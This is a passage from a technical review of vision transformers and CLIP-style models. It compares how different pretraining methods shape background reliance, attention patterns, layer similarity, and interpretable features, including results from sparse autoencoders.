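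Other CLIP models, with different architectures and training images, also lost accuracy on the unusual backgrounds, but ImageNet-trained models lost less. The drop was smaller for larger CLIP models and for those trained on better-filtered pairs. Wang and colleagues also argue theoretically that CLIP's training objective gives no additional protection against spurious cues. Xue and colleagues derived a result showing that it does, but only when captions describe enough of the variation in the images. The two results are compatible if most captions of polar bears leave out the snow.

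### How the choice of test images favours a model

Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to choose the groups, so the larger drop for CLIP does not prove that CLIP depends more on backgrounds. Suppose two models, A and B, each lose 20 points of accuracy on half of all unusual backgrounds and nothing on the other half, and their weaknesses are unrelated. Over all these backgrounds, both lose 10 points on average. A researcher who keeps only the backgrounds that lower A's accuracy will find that A loses 20 points and B loses 10, even though the two models are equally dependent on backgrounds. Selecting with B would reverse the result.

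Models trained in similar ways share many weaknesses, so a test selected with one CLIP model is likely to be hard for other CLIP models too. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP models share spurious background cues, but poor evidence about whether they have more of them than supervised models do.

The same problem can also favour CLIP. ImageNet-A consists of images that a supervised ResNet-50 misclassified, so it concentrates on the weaknesses of supervised networks. Most of the 800 photographs in Burgert's experiment were instead those that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, so they may contain more of the cues that such a network uses well.

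A fairer comparison would choose the backgrounds without using any model, or would select one test set with a CLIP model and another with a supervised model of similar accuracy and report results on both. The survey by Tu and colleagues comes closer to the first design because it used annotations of ordinary ImageNet photographs. It found neither an advantage nor a disadvantage for zero-shot CLIP on unusual backgrounds.

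## Attention and the organisation of layers

Tests with altered images show which cues a classifier needs, but not how the network combines them. Other experiments measure which patches each layer of a vision transformer attends to and how similar the representations in different layers are. Most of these experiments examine the pretrained network before researchers add an ImageNet classifier.

### How far attention reaches

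Let $a_{qk}$ be the weight that an attention head gives to patch $k$ when it updates patch $q$. The weights for each patch $q$ sum to one. The average attention distance of the head is

$$d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\sum_{k}a_{qk}\,\lVert p_q-p_k\rVert$$

where $N$ is the number of patches and $p_q$ the position of patch $q$. If every patch draws half its information from itself and half from a patch four places away, the distance is two patches, or 32 pixels in a ViT-B/16. A head that draws everything from patches two places away has the same average, so the number doesn't show how the weights are spread.

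Diversity among heads is a separate property, and one measure of it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the attention weights $a$ and $b$ of two heads in the same layer, $\sum_k a_k\ln(a_k/b_k)$. The divergence is zero when the two heads have the same weights. If one head gives two patches the weights 0.8 and 0.2 and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8, it is 0.83.

Xie, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling*, applied both measures to three ViT-B networks: DeiT, trained on labels; MoCo v3, trained by contrast between views; and SimMIM, trained to predict the raw pixels of masked patches. SimMIM makes its predictions through a single linear layer, so it has no separate decoder like MAE's.

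In DeiT and MoCo v3, the lower layers had both short-range and long-range attention heads, while the higher layers had only long-range ones. SimMIM had both kinds in every layer, and its average attention distance fell slightly with depth. Its heads also remained diverse throughout, whereas those in DeiT and MoCo v3 almost stopped differing from one another in the last three layers.

MoCo v3 receives no labels, so labels do not explain why late attention is global. The reason is probably that its loss and the supervised loss both evaluate one representation of the whole image, while a masked loss evaluates a prediction for each hidden patch. Masking settings also affect how local attention is. Using another architecture, Xie and colleagues varied the share and size of the hidden patches and found that attention was most local, and fine-tuned accuracy highest, when the average hidden pixel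 was 10 to 20 pixels from the nearest visible one.

In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined whether a head's attention weights depend on the patch it is updating. They used normalized mutual information, which is 1 if every patch attends only to itself and 0 if all patches use the same weights. The value was much lower in the later layers of MoCo v3 than in those of SimMIM. Nearly all of MoCo's late heads produced the same map for every patch, roughly the outline of the main object. DINO behaved like MoCo, and MAE and BEiT behaved like SimMIM.

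MoCo's attention layers shift all the patches of an image in the same direction. This moves different images apart, which helps a linear classifier, but leaves the patches within an image hard to distinguish. SimMIM's attention layers shift each patch differently and keep them distinct.

*Teaching Matters*, by Walmer and colleagues, extends the comparison to six kinds of training: labels, CLIP, DINO, MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT. Attention distance fell around layers 3 to 6 in all six networks. It then stayed lower in MAE and BEiT but rose in the other four networks, whose last layers had only global heads. On this measure, CLIP is therefore similar to the supervised and contrastive networks, although it was trained on completely different images.

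The supervised networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, while the other five kinds received no ImageNet-1K fine-tuning. Some of the supervised networks' behaviour could come from this fine-tuning, but the global attention in their late layers probably doesn't, because Xie and colleagues also found it in DeiT. The fine-tuning matters more when comparing accuracy. When Walmer and colleagues classified ImageNet images by their nearest neighbours in feature space, the supervised ViT-B scored 83.8%, DINO 76.1%, CLIP 75.8% and MAE 45.2%, but only the supervised network had already been trained on those labels.

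### Spatial frequencies and texture

The patches of an image form a grid, so each unit's activations can be treated as a small picture and broken down into waves. This is Fourier analysis. Activations of 1, 1, 1, 1 along a row of patches contain only the lowest frequency, and 1, −1, 1, −1 contain only the highest. Park and colleagues compared the amplitudes at the two extremes:

$$\Delta=\log A_{\text{highest}}-\log A_{\text{lowest}}$$

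SimMIM had a higher $\Delta$ than MoCo v3, which means relatively more change from one patch to the next. Park and colleagues equate low frequencies with shape and high frequencies with texture, so they infer that contrastive training favours shape and masking favours texture.

The spectrum alone can't establish this, because it describes differences between patches rather than between pixels. The shortest wave it can represent spans two patches, or 32 pixels. A unit that responds to elephant skin could be active in every patch of the animal's body, which would be a mostly low-frequency pattern, whereas the activation of a unit that responds to the animal's outline would change abruptly from patch to patch.

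Park and colleagues ran two further tests that are more direct. On images with altered textures, a linear probe on MoCo classified by shape more often than a supervised network did, while a probe on SimMIM did so less often. They also added noise of different frequencies to ordinary photographs. High-frequency noise, which disrupts fine detail, lowered SimMIM's accuracy much more than MoCo's. Both differences persisted after fine-tuning on ImageNet but were considerably smaller.

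The comparison between MoCo v3 and SimMIM is better evidence about masking and texture than the surveys, because both models have the same architecture and were trained on the same ImageNet-1K images. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the masked loss. MoCo v3 trains on views with random blur and altered colours, so it has to learn features that survive the loss of fine detail, and its robustness to high-frequency noise may come from those augmentations. Park and colleagues also tested shape and texture only with SimMIM, not with MAE.

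A masked network can also represent large shapes despite its local attention. In the figure-ground tests, MAE's features were enough to tell surrounded shapes from their backgrounds. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation that fits this result. It models images as having dominant global features and much weaker local ones. In its analysis, MAE learns both, while contrastive training learns mainly the global features, even when the imbalance is mild.

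### Comparing layers with CKA

Two networks can represent the same information with different units, so comparing them unit by unit would be misleading. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares instead how they arrange a set of images. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers, with one row per image and each column shifted to an average of zero. Linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

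where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or rescaling either representation leaves it unchanged.

A high CKA between two classifiers' layers doesn't mean that the classifiers have the same cues available. For example, four images might show a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a car on grass and a car on sand. Layer A encodes only the object, as 1, 1, −1, −1, and layer B only the background, as 1, −1, 1, −1. Their CKA is 0. Layer C encodes both equally strongly, and its CKA with A is 0.71. If C encodes the object three times as strongly as the background, its CKA with A rises to 0.99, even though a linear classifier could read the background perfectly from C and not at all from A.

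Xie and colleagues used CKA to compare the layers within each network. Every pair of layers in SimMIM scored about 0.9 or more, while some pairs in DeiT scored as low as 0.5. MoCo v3 resembled SimMIM on this measure, although its attention had resembled DeiT's.

If masked pretraining makes layers similar, their order should matter less. Xie and colleagues tested this with SwinV2-B, a transformer that computes attention within windows, by shuffling the pretrained layers before fine-tuning. In human pose estimation, the masked network lost 0.3 points and the supervised one lost 0.9. In depth estimation, the error rose by 0.052 for the masked network and 0.067 for the supervised one, so neither network's layers were fully interchangeable.

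Not all masked networks have such uniform layers. *ViT-Split* (2025) reports that the large MAE, DINOv2 and SAM (a model for outlining objects) each have two groups of similar layers, one early and one late.

Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Objectives Matter*, used CKA to compare MAE, MoCo v3 and DINO, all ViT-B/16 networks trained on ImageNet. MoCo and DINO were very similar except in their last three blocks, and both were very different from MAE. The first quarter of MAE's layers corresponded to the first half of the other two networks' layers, and the rest of MAE's layers corresponded to their second half.

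Within each block, the fully connected layers were fairly similar across losses, while the attention and normalization layers were much less similar. This agrees with the measurements of attention distance, since the networks differ most in how they gather information from other patches.

Walmer and colleagues, however, found that MAE's final class token was as similar to those of DINO and MoCo as to that of BEiT, the other masked network, and that its final patch representations were closer to those of DINO and MoCo than to BEiT's. Walmer's comparison covers only the output of the last block, whereas Shekhar's includes the separate operations inside every block. BEiT is also an unusual reference point because its last layers act as a decoder. The disagreement is a reason not to describe MAE and contrastive networks as similar or dissimilar overall.

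### Why fine-tuning helps masked models so much

As noted earlier, MAE's ViT-L is 11.4 points more accurate after fine-tuning than with a linear probe. Experiments that train part of the network, or give the probe more layers to read, help to explain this gap. He and colleagues ran those with ViT-L, and Shekhar and colleagues those with ViT-B:

| MAE network | What training on ImageNet labels adjusts | Accuracy |
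|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | linear probe on the last layer | 67.7% |
| ViT-B | linear probe on all layers | 70.1% |
| ViT-L | linear probe on the last layer | 73.5% |
| ViT-L | fully connected part of the last block | 79.1% |
| ViT-L | whole last block | 81.0% |
| ViT-L | all weights | 84.9% |

Some of MAE's class information is in its earlier layers. Giving the probe all layers instead of only the last raised accuracy by 2.4 points for MAE but lowered it by about half a point for DINO and MoCo v3, whose last layers already contain nearly everything the probe can use.

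The last layers of MAE's encoder also prepare for reconstruction. He and colleagues varied the depth of the decoder, which takes over some of that work. Linear-probe accuracy rose from 65.5% with one decoder block to 73.5% with eight. Fine-tuned accuracy barely changed, from 84.8% to 84.9%, because fine-tuning can adapt the last layers to classification. SimMIM has no such decoder, and Park and colleagues found that its best linear probe came from a middle layer and was still less accurate than MoCo's best.

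Extracting some of the information requires a non-linear step, but estimates of how much differ widely. He and colleagues gained 5.6 points by adjusting the fully connected part of the last block. Shekhar and colleagues gained 1.3 points by placing a new three-layer network on MAE's class token. Their network was smaller, and they trained the added layers from scratch, but neither difference has been shown to explain the discrepancy.

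MAE's features also keep distinctions that a classifier should ignore. Shekhar and colleagues trained a generator to produce images from a network's class token. It produced objects facing either way from MoCo's and DINO's features, but only in the original orientation from MAE's, so MAE's features still encoded whether an animal faced left or right. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, they no longer did.

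Fine-tuning changed MAE's attention most. Its attention and normalization layers, which had differed most from MoCo's, became the most similar. Adding the intermediate layers to a linear probe on the last layer no longer improved the probe. Supervised fine-tuning thus moved MAE towards the organisation that contrastive pretraining produces without labels.

Park and colleagues tested the link between this gap and locality more directly by restricting MoCo's attention to a neighbourhood around each patch. Smaller neighbourhoods lowered linear-probe accuracy and raised fine-tuned accuracy. Local attention can therefore produce part of the contrast between the two scores even without masking.

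A linear probe on MAE can use only the class information that is linearly available in layers trained for reconstruction. Its mistakes, including its greater dependence on backgrounds in Hesse's survey, are therefore weak evidence about the fine-tuned model.

### Newer models

Recent work finds the same broad differences but shows that the loss alone doesn't determine how attention is organised. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained MAE and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, from scratch on ImageNet-1K. With a ViT-L, linear probes scored 60.3% on MAE's features and 83.4% on DINOv3's. MAE's pretraining was much shorter than in the original recipe and somewhat shorter than DINOv3's, so the size of the gap is specific to these runs.

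They then trained the same architectures by starting with four layers and inserting copies until there were 24. In the grown MAE, attention alternated between global and local in a cycle matching the four-layer steps. Its linear-probe accuracy rose to 63.6%, with about 20% less computation. The grown DINOv3 shifted from local to global attention earlier than the ordinary one. The images, loss and final architecture were the same, so the changes came from how the network was built.

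Newer image-text networks also concentrate information at a few positions. *RADIO1D* (2026) compares DINOv3 with SigLIP 2 by calculating CKA between features at different positions in the image. Neighbouring positions were strongly related in DINOv3. SigLIP 2 had the lowest average similarity between positions, and three of its patch vectors acted as summaries of the whole image. These vectors no longer mainly describe the patch at their own position, so a map of SigLIP 2's patches is hard to read.

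### From attention to reliance

Attention maps are tempting as explanations because they can be laid over the image. But a map shows only the weights. The output of a head for patch $q$ is

$$o_q=\sum_k a_{qk}\,v_k$$

where $v_k$ is the information that the head takes from patch $k$. Suppose the class token gives a cow patch a weight of 0.8 and a grass patch 0.2, and the later layers simply add up their evidence for "cow". If the cow patch carries 0.5 units of evidence and the grass patch 4, they contribute 0.4 and 0.8. The map highlights the cow, but the grass counts twice as much. Even if the cow patch decided the class, the map wouldn't show whether it did so through shape, texture or colour. By the later layers, its vector may also contain information about the grass.

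Measurements on real networks confirm that an attention map can differ from what a network's decision depends on. Walmer and colleagues found sparse, repeating patterns with no apparent spatial meaning in the middle and late layers of supervised and CLIP networks, yet through those layers the features of same-class images kept forming purer clusters. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) likewise finds that artefacts make the maps of CLIP and DeiT III hard to interpret. DINOv2's maps are cleaner, especially in a version with registers, which are extra vectors that can hold global information in place of the patches. Conversely, DINO's maps follow objects, but in Hesse's survey its linear probes depended on backgrounds about as much as supervised networks did.

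A network can locate objects even if its last layer lacks clean attention maps. In all six of Walmer's networks, the best heads already matched the main object by layers 3 to 6. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) also finds information about objects in heads throughout DINO networks, and in MAE.

Interventions give stronger evidence than attention maps. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) studies scenes with two people, in which certain attention heads connect a body part with the rest of the same person. The researchers identified a component that directs this attention and swapped it between the two people. In DINOv3, the head went from favouring the first person by 0.48 to favouring the second by 0.15, while a control change of equal size had almost no effect. The result in MAE was much the same. The swap also reversed which person SigLIP's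 head favoured, though less predictably, but it did not do so for the selected head in the supervised network.

This shows what directs the attention of those heads, but not whether an ImageNet classifier relies on their output. Testing that would require changing the attention and then measuring how the classifier labels images with altered shapes, textures or backgrounds. Park and colleagues restricted MoCo's attention, but they reported only its accuracy on ImageNet.

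## Concepts and individual features inside the networks

Attention distance and CKA describe whole heads and layers. Researchers use other interpretability methods to look for single units or directions that represent particular properties, such as stripes, wheels or blue feathers. If one kind of pretraining produced a separate direction for each property, people could more easily check which properties a classifier relies on.

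### Outlier features as a sign of robustness

Crabbé and colleagues asked what robust networks have inside them that other networks lack. They examined the last layer of the image encoder, which feeds directly into the classifier, in 39 networks:

- 16 zero-shot CLIP models with five architectures, trained on OpenAI's pairs, LAION-400M, LAION-2B, DataComp, YFCC-15M or Conceptual Captions;
- the same 16 models after ten passes of fine-tuning on ImageNet;
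- four networks trained only on ImageNet labels;
- three CLIP models that Fang and colleagues had trained on ImageNet-Captions, the ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr texts.

The ImageNet-Captions models share CLIP's loss and use of captions but not its web images. The ResNet-50s show how the groups differ. The last column follows from the baseline that Crabbé and colleagues fitted to ImageNet-trained models:

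| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI's pairs, zero-shot | 60% | 44% | 21 points |
| the same model, fine-tuned | 76% | 43% | 8 points |
| ImageNet labels | 70% | 30% | 0 points |
| CLIP, ImageNet-Captions, zero-shot | 27% | 9% | −1 point |

In many of the robust models, a few numbers in the last layer were far larger than the rest. Crabbé and colleagues call these outlier features, a term from research on language models, and detect them with kurtosis. For an image whose representation consists of the activations $h_1,\dots,h_d$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the kurtosis is

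$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

They average this value over the ImageNet test images. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the kurtosis is 3. The fourth power makes the measure very sensitive to extreme values. For example, if 999 activations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and one more activation equals 10, the kurtosis rises to about 11.

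Most of the zero-shot CLIP models trained on web images had a kurtosis well above 3, including some with ResNet encoders. The supervised networks and the ImageNet-Captions models stayed near 3. Fine-tuning lowered the kurtosis of CLIP models along with their effective robustness. The same happened in two CoCa models, which learn from image-text pairs but also learn to write captions:

| CoCa model | Classifier | Effective robustness | Kurtosis |
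|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | zero-shot | 24 points | 12.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | fine-tuned | 14 points | 3.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | zero-shot | 34 points | 15.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | fine-tuned | 21 points | 4.6 |

Computing kurtosis requires no shifted test images, so Crabbé and colleagues suggest it as a quick check when a developer doesn't know what shift to expect. In their collection, only robust models had high kurtosis. Low kurtosis is much less informative. The fine-tuned CoCa ViT-L/14, for example, is nearly as robust as the zero-shot ViT-B/32 but has less than half its kurtosis. A developer who relied on kurtosis would underestimate the robustness of many fine-tuned CLIP models.

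Outlier features could also accompany robustness without causing it. Crabbé and colleagues propose that large, varied pretraining data produces both, which agrees with what Fang and colleagues concluded about robustness. Crabbé and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar extreme activations in transformers pretrained on large datasets but not in transformers trained on ImageNet. Language-model researchers had instead suspected that the Adam optimizer causes outlier features. Crabbé and colleagues trained their supervised ResNets with a version of Adam and found no outlier features, so the optimizer alone is not enough to produce them.

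Crabbé and colleagues removed the directions that matter least to the classifier, and could delete about 80% of them with little effect on accuracy or robustness. Supervised networks also kept their accuracy, so tolerating this deletion does not distinguish robust models. The experiment does not test whether outlier features cause robustness. That would require removing the outlier features and checking whether accuracy falls more on shifted images than on ordinary ones.

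Crabbé and colleagues also averaged the weights of each CLIP model with those of its fine-tuned version, in varying proportions. As the share of fine-tuned weights increased, kurtosis and effective robustness mostly fell together. The number of concepts in the representation also fell, although they reject that number as an indicator of robustness. Two quantities can evidently fall together during this averaging for unrelated reasons.

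### Counting concepts

A classifier multiplies the representation by a weight matrix $W$ with one row per class. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate steps:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the representation, $u_i$ describes how movement along that direction changes the class scores, and $\sigma_i$ gives the size of the effect. Crabbé and colleagues tested which human concepts each $v_i$ represents. They used Broden, a set of 63,305 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts, textures, colours and materials.

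For each concept, Crabbé and colleagues took equal numbers of images with and without it and ranked them by how far they lie along the direction $v_i$. Average precision measures how close to the top the ranking places the images with the concept. If three images with the concept come first, second and fourth among six, the share of images with the concept up to each of those ranks is 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision is the mean of these shares, 0.92. They counted a concept as present if at least one direction reached 0.9. Thresholds of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.95 led to the same conclusions.

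Zero-shot CLIP models represented more concepts than supervised or fine-tuned networks with the same architecture. All three kinds of network shared most concepts, from 237 in the ResNet-101s to 516 in the ViT-B/16s. Between 77 and 105 concepts appeared only in the zero-shot model. In the larger CoCa model, fine-tuning reduced the number of concepts from 747 to 629.

Robustness does not explain the difference, because two of the three ImageNet-Captions models also represented many concepts. One of the two was trained on the photographs' titles and the other on titles and descriptions. The third was also given the photographers' tags and represented barely more concepts than the supervised ResNet-50. All three were trained on the same photographs with the same loss, so Crabbé and colleagues attribute the concepts to the text. They suggest that tags are less diverse than titles and descriptions.

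The comparison is well matched, but it includes only one network for each kind of text, and the variation between training runs is unknown. It also shows that adding text can reduce the number of concepts, which a simple account of language supervision would not predict. The evidence is stronger for an effect of wording than for a general rule that captions enrich features.

The count also depends on which directions are chosen. A network may represent "striped" as a combination of two directions, neither of which reaches 0.9 alone. A linear probe could then find the concept even though it isn't counted. The directions come from text embeddings in a zero-shot model and from training on labels in a supervised network, so the method may favour CLIP when the concepts are words.

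Crabbé and colleagues also identified the most important direction in each model, based on both $\sigma_i$ and how closely the images' representations align with $v_i$. In OpenAI's two ViT-B models, this direction corresponded best to "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". After fine-tuning, the top concept was "martial arts gym" in one model and "tennis court" in the other. Fine-tuning seems to replace general textures with specific scenes.

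A direction can be important by this formula without changing the predicted class, because it can add nearly the same amount to every class score. These textures therefore do not show that CLIP classifies by texture.

### Several concepts in one direction

A unit or direction is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. A well-known example is a unit in an older convolutional network that responds to both cats and cars. If such a unit is active, an observer can't tell which of the two the network has detected. Crabbé and colleagues estimated polysemanticity by averaging the number of Broden concepts per direction:

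| Training of the CLIP model | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pairs | 3.0 | 3.5 | 14.1 | 14.5 |
| YFCC-15M | 6.4 | 7.8 | – | – |
| LAION-2B | – | – | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| ImageNet-Captions, titles | 10.5 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet-Captions, titles, descriptions and tags | 4.5 | – | – | – |

They conclude that CLIP models are highly polysemantic and therefore hard to interpret. The table lists no supervised networks, so it does not show that CLIP's directions are more mixed than those of other classifiers. Architecture matters a great deal, since OpenAI's vision transformers have about four times as many concepts per direction as its ResNets, even though both were trained on the same images with the same loss.

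The measure also counts related concepts separately. A direction that responds to bedrooms could match "bedroom", "bed" and "headboard", even though a person would find it easy to interpret. The figures also imply that directions overlap extensively. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 outputs 512 numbers, so 14.5 concepts per direction make about 7,400 matches. With only 1,197 concepts, each concept that appears must match at least six directions on average. People therefore can't tell whether the network has detected a bed by reading one number.

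### Units that respond to ideas

Some individual units in CLIP are easier to describe. In 2021, Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in CLIP's ResNets. According to Crabbé and colleagues' summary of the work, these neurons respond to a concept in many different settings. Goh's group also found many polysemantic neurons in the same kind of network, so not all of its units are easy to describe.

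Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, used feature visualization to look for such units in vision transformers. The technique starts from random pixels and changes them step by step to make one unit as active as possible. Without further constraints, the result is often a meaningless high-frequency pattern. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore penalized abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and optimized the image under random shifts, colour changes and noise, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes remain.

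Units inside the fully connected layers gave recognizable pictures, but the vectors used to compute attention gave uninterpretable ones. In a ViT-B/16, the fully connected layers expand each patch's 768 numbers to 3,072, and Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers let the network represent different properties separately.

In networks trained only on images, units responded to objects, shapes and textures. In CLIP, Ghiasi and colleagues found units for more abstract ideas. One responded to varied scenes related to music and another to images associated with death. Others seemed to correspond to adjectives or prepositions in captions.

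Even a striking synthetic picture can mislead, so Ghiasi and colleagues showed it next to the ImageNet photographs that activated the unit most and mapped the unit's activity across the patches. One unit's picture looked like gravel, and in a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, the unit was active on the road but not on the lizard. Such maps are less useful in the last layer, where the patches have exchanged so much information that a single patch is often enough to classify the image. When Ghiasi and colleagues applied a ViT-B/16's ImageNet classifier to individual patches instead of the class token, average accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 75.8%.

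The images that activate a unit most show only one end of its range. A unit may respond moderately to thousands of unrelated pictures even if the ten images that activate it most all show funerals, and a classifier can use those responses too. Calling it a "death neuron" also overstates the evidence, because dark colours, crosses or stone surfaces could account for some of the response.

### How sparse autoencoders separate features

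Networks may represent more properties than they have units. Suppose a layer has two units, and cow, grass and snow correspond to the vectors $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. All three properties change the first unit, so it has no simple meaning on its own. But if only one property is present at a time, three new units can identify it, each by detecting one of the three vectors.

A sparse autoencoder learns such a set of vectors from examples. For an activation vector $x$, it computes

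$$z=\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets, and $z$ has many more entries than $x$. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalizes errors in reconstructing the activations, and the second keeps most entries of $z$ at or near zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active units and a less accurate reconstruction. Some versions keep the $K$ largest entries and set the rest to zero. Researchers then inspect the images or patches that activate each unit. The method does not change the original network, so they can apply it to networks with any kind of pretraining.

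In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 24,576 units on CLIP's and DINOv2's activations for ImageNet photographs. One of CLIP's units responded to accidents, including car crashes, crashed planes and cartoons of collisions. The closest DINOv2 unit they found responded to only some of these images, and its strongest ImageNet examples did not show crashes. DINOv2 instead had units for visual details such as crumpled metal.

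Another CLIP unit responded to images of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. A DINOv2 unit also responded to the Brazilian images, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. Stevens and colleagues conclude that language supervision produces concepts that hold across visual styles and cultural contexts.

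Their examples are consistent with Liu and colleagues' comparison of CLIP and DINO. That comparison is stronger evidence that language has an effect, because both networks were trained on the same images.

Stevens and colleagues also searched in only one direction, picking a clear unit in CLIP and looking for its equivalent in DINOv2. Starting from a clear unit in DINOv2, they might have found only fragments of it in CLIP. Even without a single "accident" unit, DINOv2 could represent accidents through several units together. A linear probe trained on accident images in one style and tested on another would show whether it does.

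### Changing a feature to test its meaning

A sparse autoencoder also lets researchers change one feature and observe the effect. Stevens and colleagues encode the activations, alter one entry of $z$ and reconstruct the activations. They then add back the autoencoder's original reconstruction error so that it does not affect the comparison.

In a bird classifier built on CLIP, suppressing the unit for blue feathers changed the prediction for a photograph of a blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In a DINOv2 network with a linear layer that labels every patch, suppressing the unit for sand changed the labels of sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels nearly unchanged.

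The outputs changed as expected in both networks, so precise editing does not require captions. But these selected examples are about feathers and sand and do not show that an ImageNet classifier uses the "accident" unit.

### Features that networks share

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trains one set of features for three networks, which avoids the search for matching units. The networks are DINOv2, the image-text model SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Each has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share the same 6,144 features. At each training step, one network's activations determine which features are active, and those features are trained to reconstruct the activations of all three networks.

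To measure how evenly the networks use a feature, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often it was active in each. If $p_i$ is network $i$'s share of the total, the firing entropy is

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i\ln p_i$$

The entropy is 1 if all three networks use the feature equally often, 0.63 if two use it equally often and the third never does, and 0 if only one uses it. More than 1,000 features had an entropy near 1, a second group had values around 0.6, and very few were close to 0. The shared features included colours, curves, dog faces and groups of animals.

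The networks can respond equally often but to different images, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often all three responded together. Averaged over features, all three did so in 34% of the cases where SigLIP, the image-text network, responded, compared with 33% for the supervised network and 27% for DINOv2. By this measure, DINOv2 has the least in common with the other two.

A few features were specific to one network. DINOv2 had features for converging perspective lines, tilted views and the corners of boxes. Thasarathan and colleagues think DINOv2 learned these by matching different views of an image and predicting masked patches. SigLIP had features that responded both to a thing and to its written name or other text about it, which image-text training would encourage.

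The method favours shared features because each one has to help reconstruct the activations of all three networks, so the share of common features doesn't measure how much the networks have in common. When Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each network, only 23% of the universal features had a close match in SigLIP's autoencoder, 26% in DINOv2's and 38% in the supervised network's, so the features found depend on the autoencoder as well as the network.

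They also report a correlation of 0.63 between how often the networks agree on a feature and how important it is, measured by how much it contributes to reconstructing the activations. Both quantities tend to rise when a feature is active often, which accounts for part of the correlation. A feature can also help with reconstruction without influencing the predicted class.

### Testing the features against annotations

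Many papers on sparse autoencoders rely on examples chosen because they are easy to understand. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, instead tested autoencoder units against existing human labels on images. They used bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes and everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object.

They compare the images that activate a unit with the images that have the attribute. The F1 score combines precision, the share of active images that have the attribute, with recall, the share of images with the attribute that activate the unit:

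$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Klotz and colleagues found that combinations of up to three units matched the annotations better than single units did, so it is often wrong to expect one unit per concept. For example, suppose 90 birds have striped bellies, and a unit is active for 60 birds, 45 of them striped. Its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.5 and its F1 score 0.6. If a second unit adds 30 of the missing striped birds and 10 birds without stripes, the combined F1 score is 0.79.

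A unit may match an attribute only because it responds to something that usually appears with that attribute. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as turning a bird's solid breast into a spotted one, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Suppose the units for "spotted" are active in 20% of the images before the change and 60% after, while those for "solid" fall from 70% to 40%. The score adds the rise and the fall, giving $0.4+0.3=0.7$. The edits are imperfect, and people rejected about one in ten bird pairs in a sample that had passed the automatic check.

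Both scores dropped sharply for autoencoders with random weights, but an existing measure of how consistently a unit responds to similar images hardly changed. A good result on that measure therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder has learned anything.

Larger autoencoders were not always better either. On the bird images, one common design matched the annotations better as it grew from 128 to 2,048 units, but its response to the edited images peaked early in that range and then fell steeply. A larger autoencoder has more units that could match a concept by chance. Stevens and colleagues used even larger autoencoders but trained them on far more images, so the best size for theirs may differ.

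All the autoencoders also recovered less of the annotated information than linear probes did on the same CLIP representations. This supports the earlier caution about DINOv2 and accidents, that a network can contain a concept even if its autoencoder has no good unit for it.

Annotations make the test less dependent on chosen examples, but they cover only what people thought to label. They include bird attributes such as "yellow crown" but would miss DINOv2's sensitivity to converging lines. Broden has the same limitation. CLIP learned from words, so lists of words probably suit it better than a network trained on images alone. Klotz and colleagues also used the annotations as a substitute for asking people to rate how understandable the units are.

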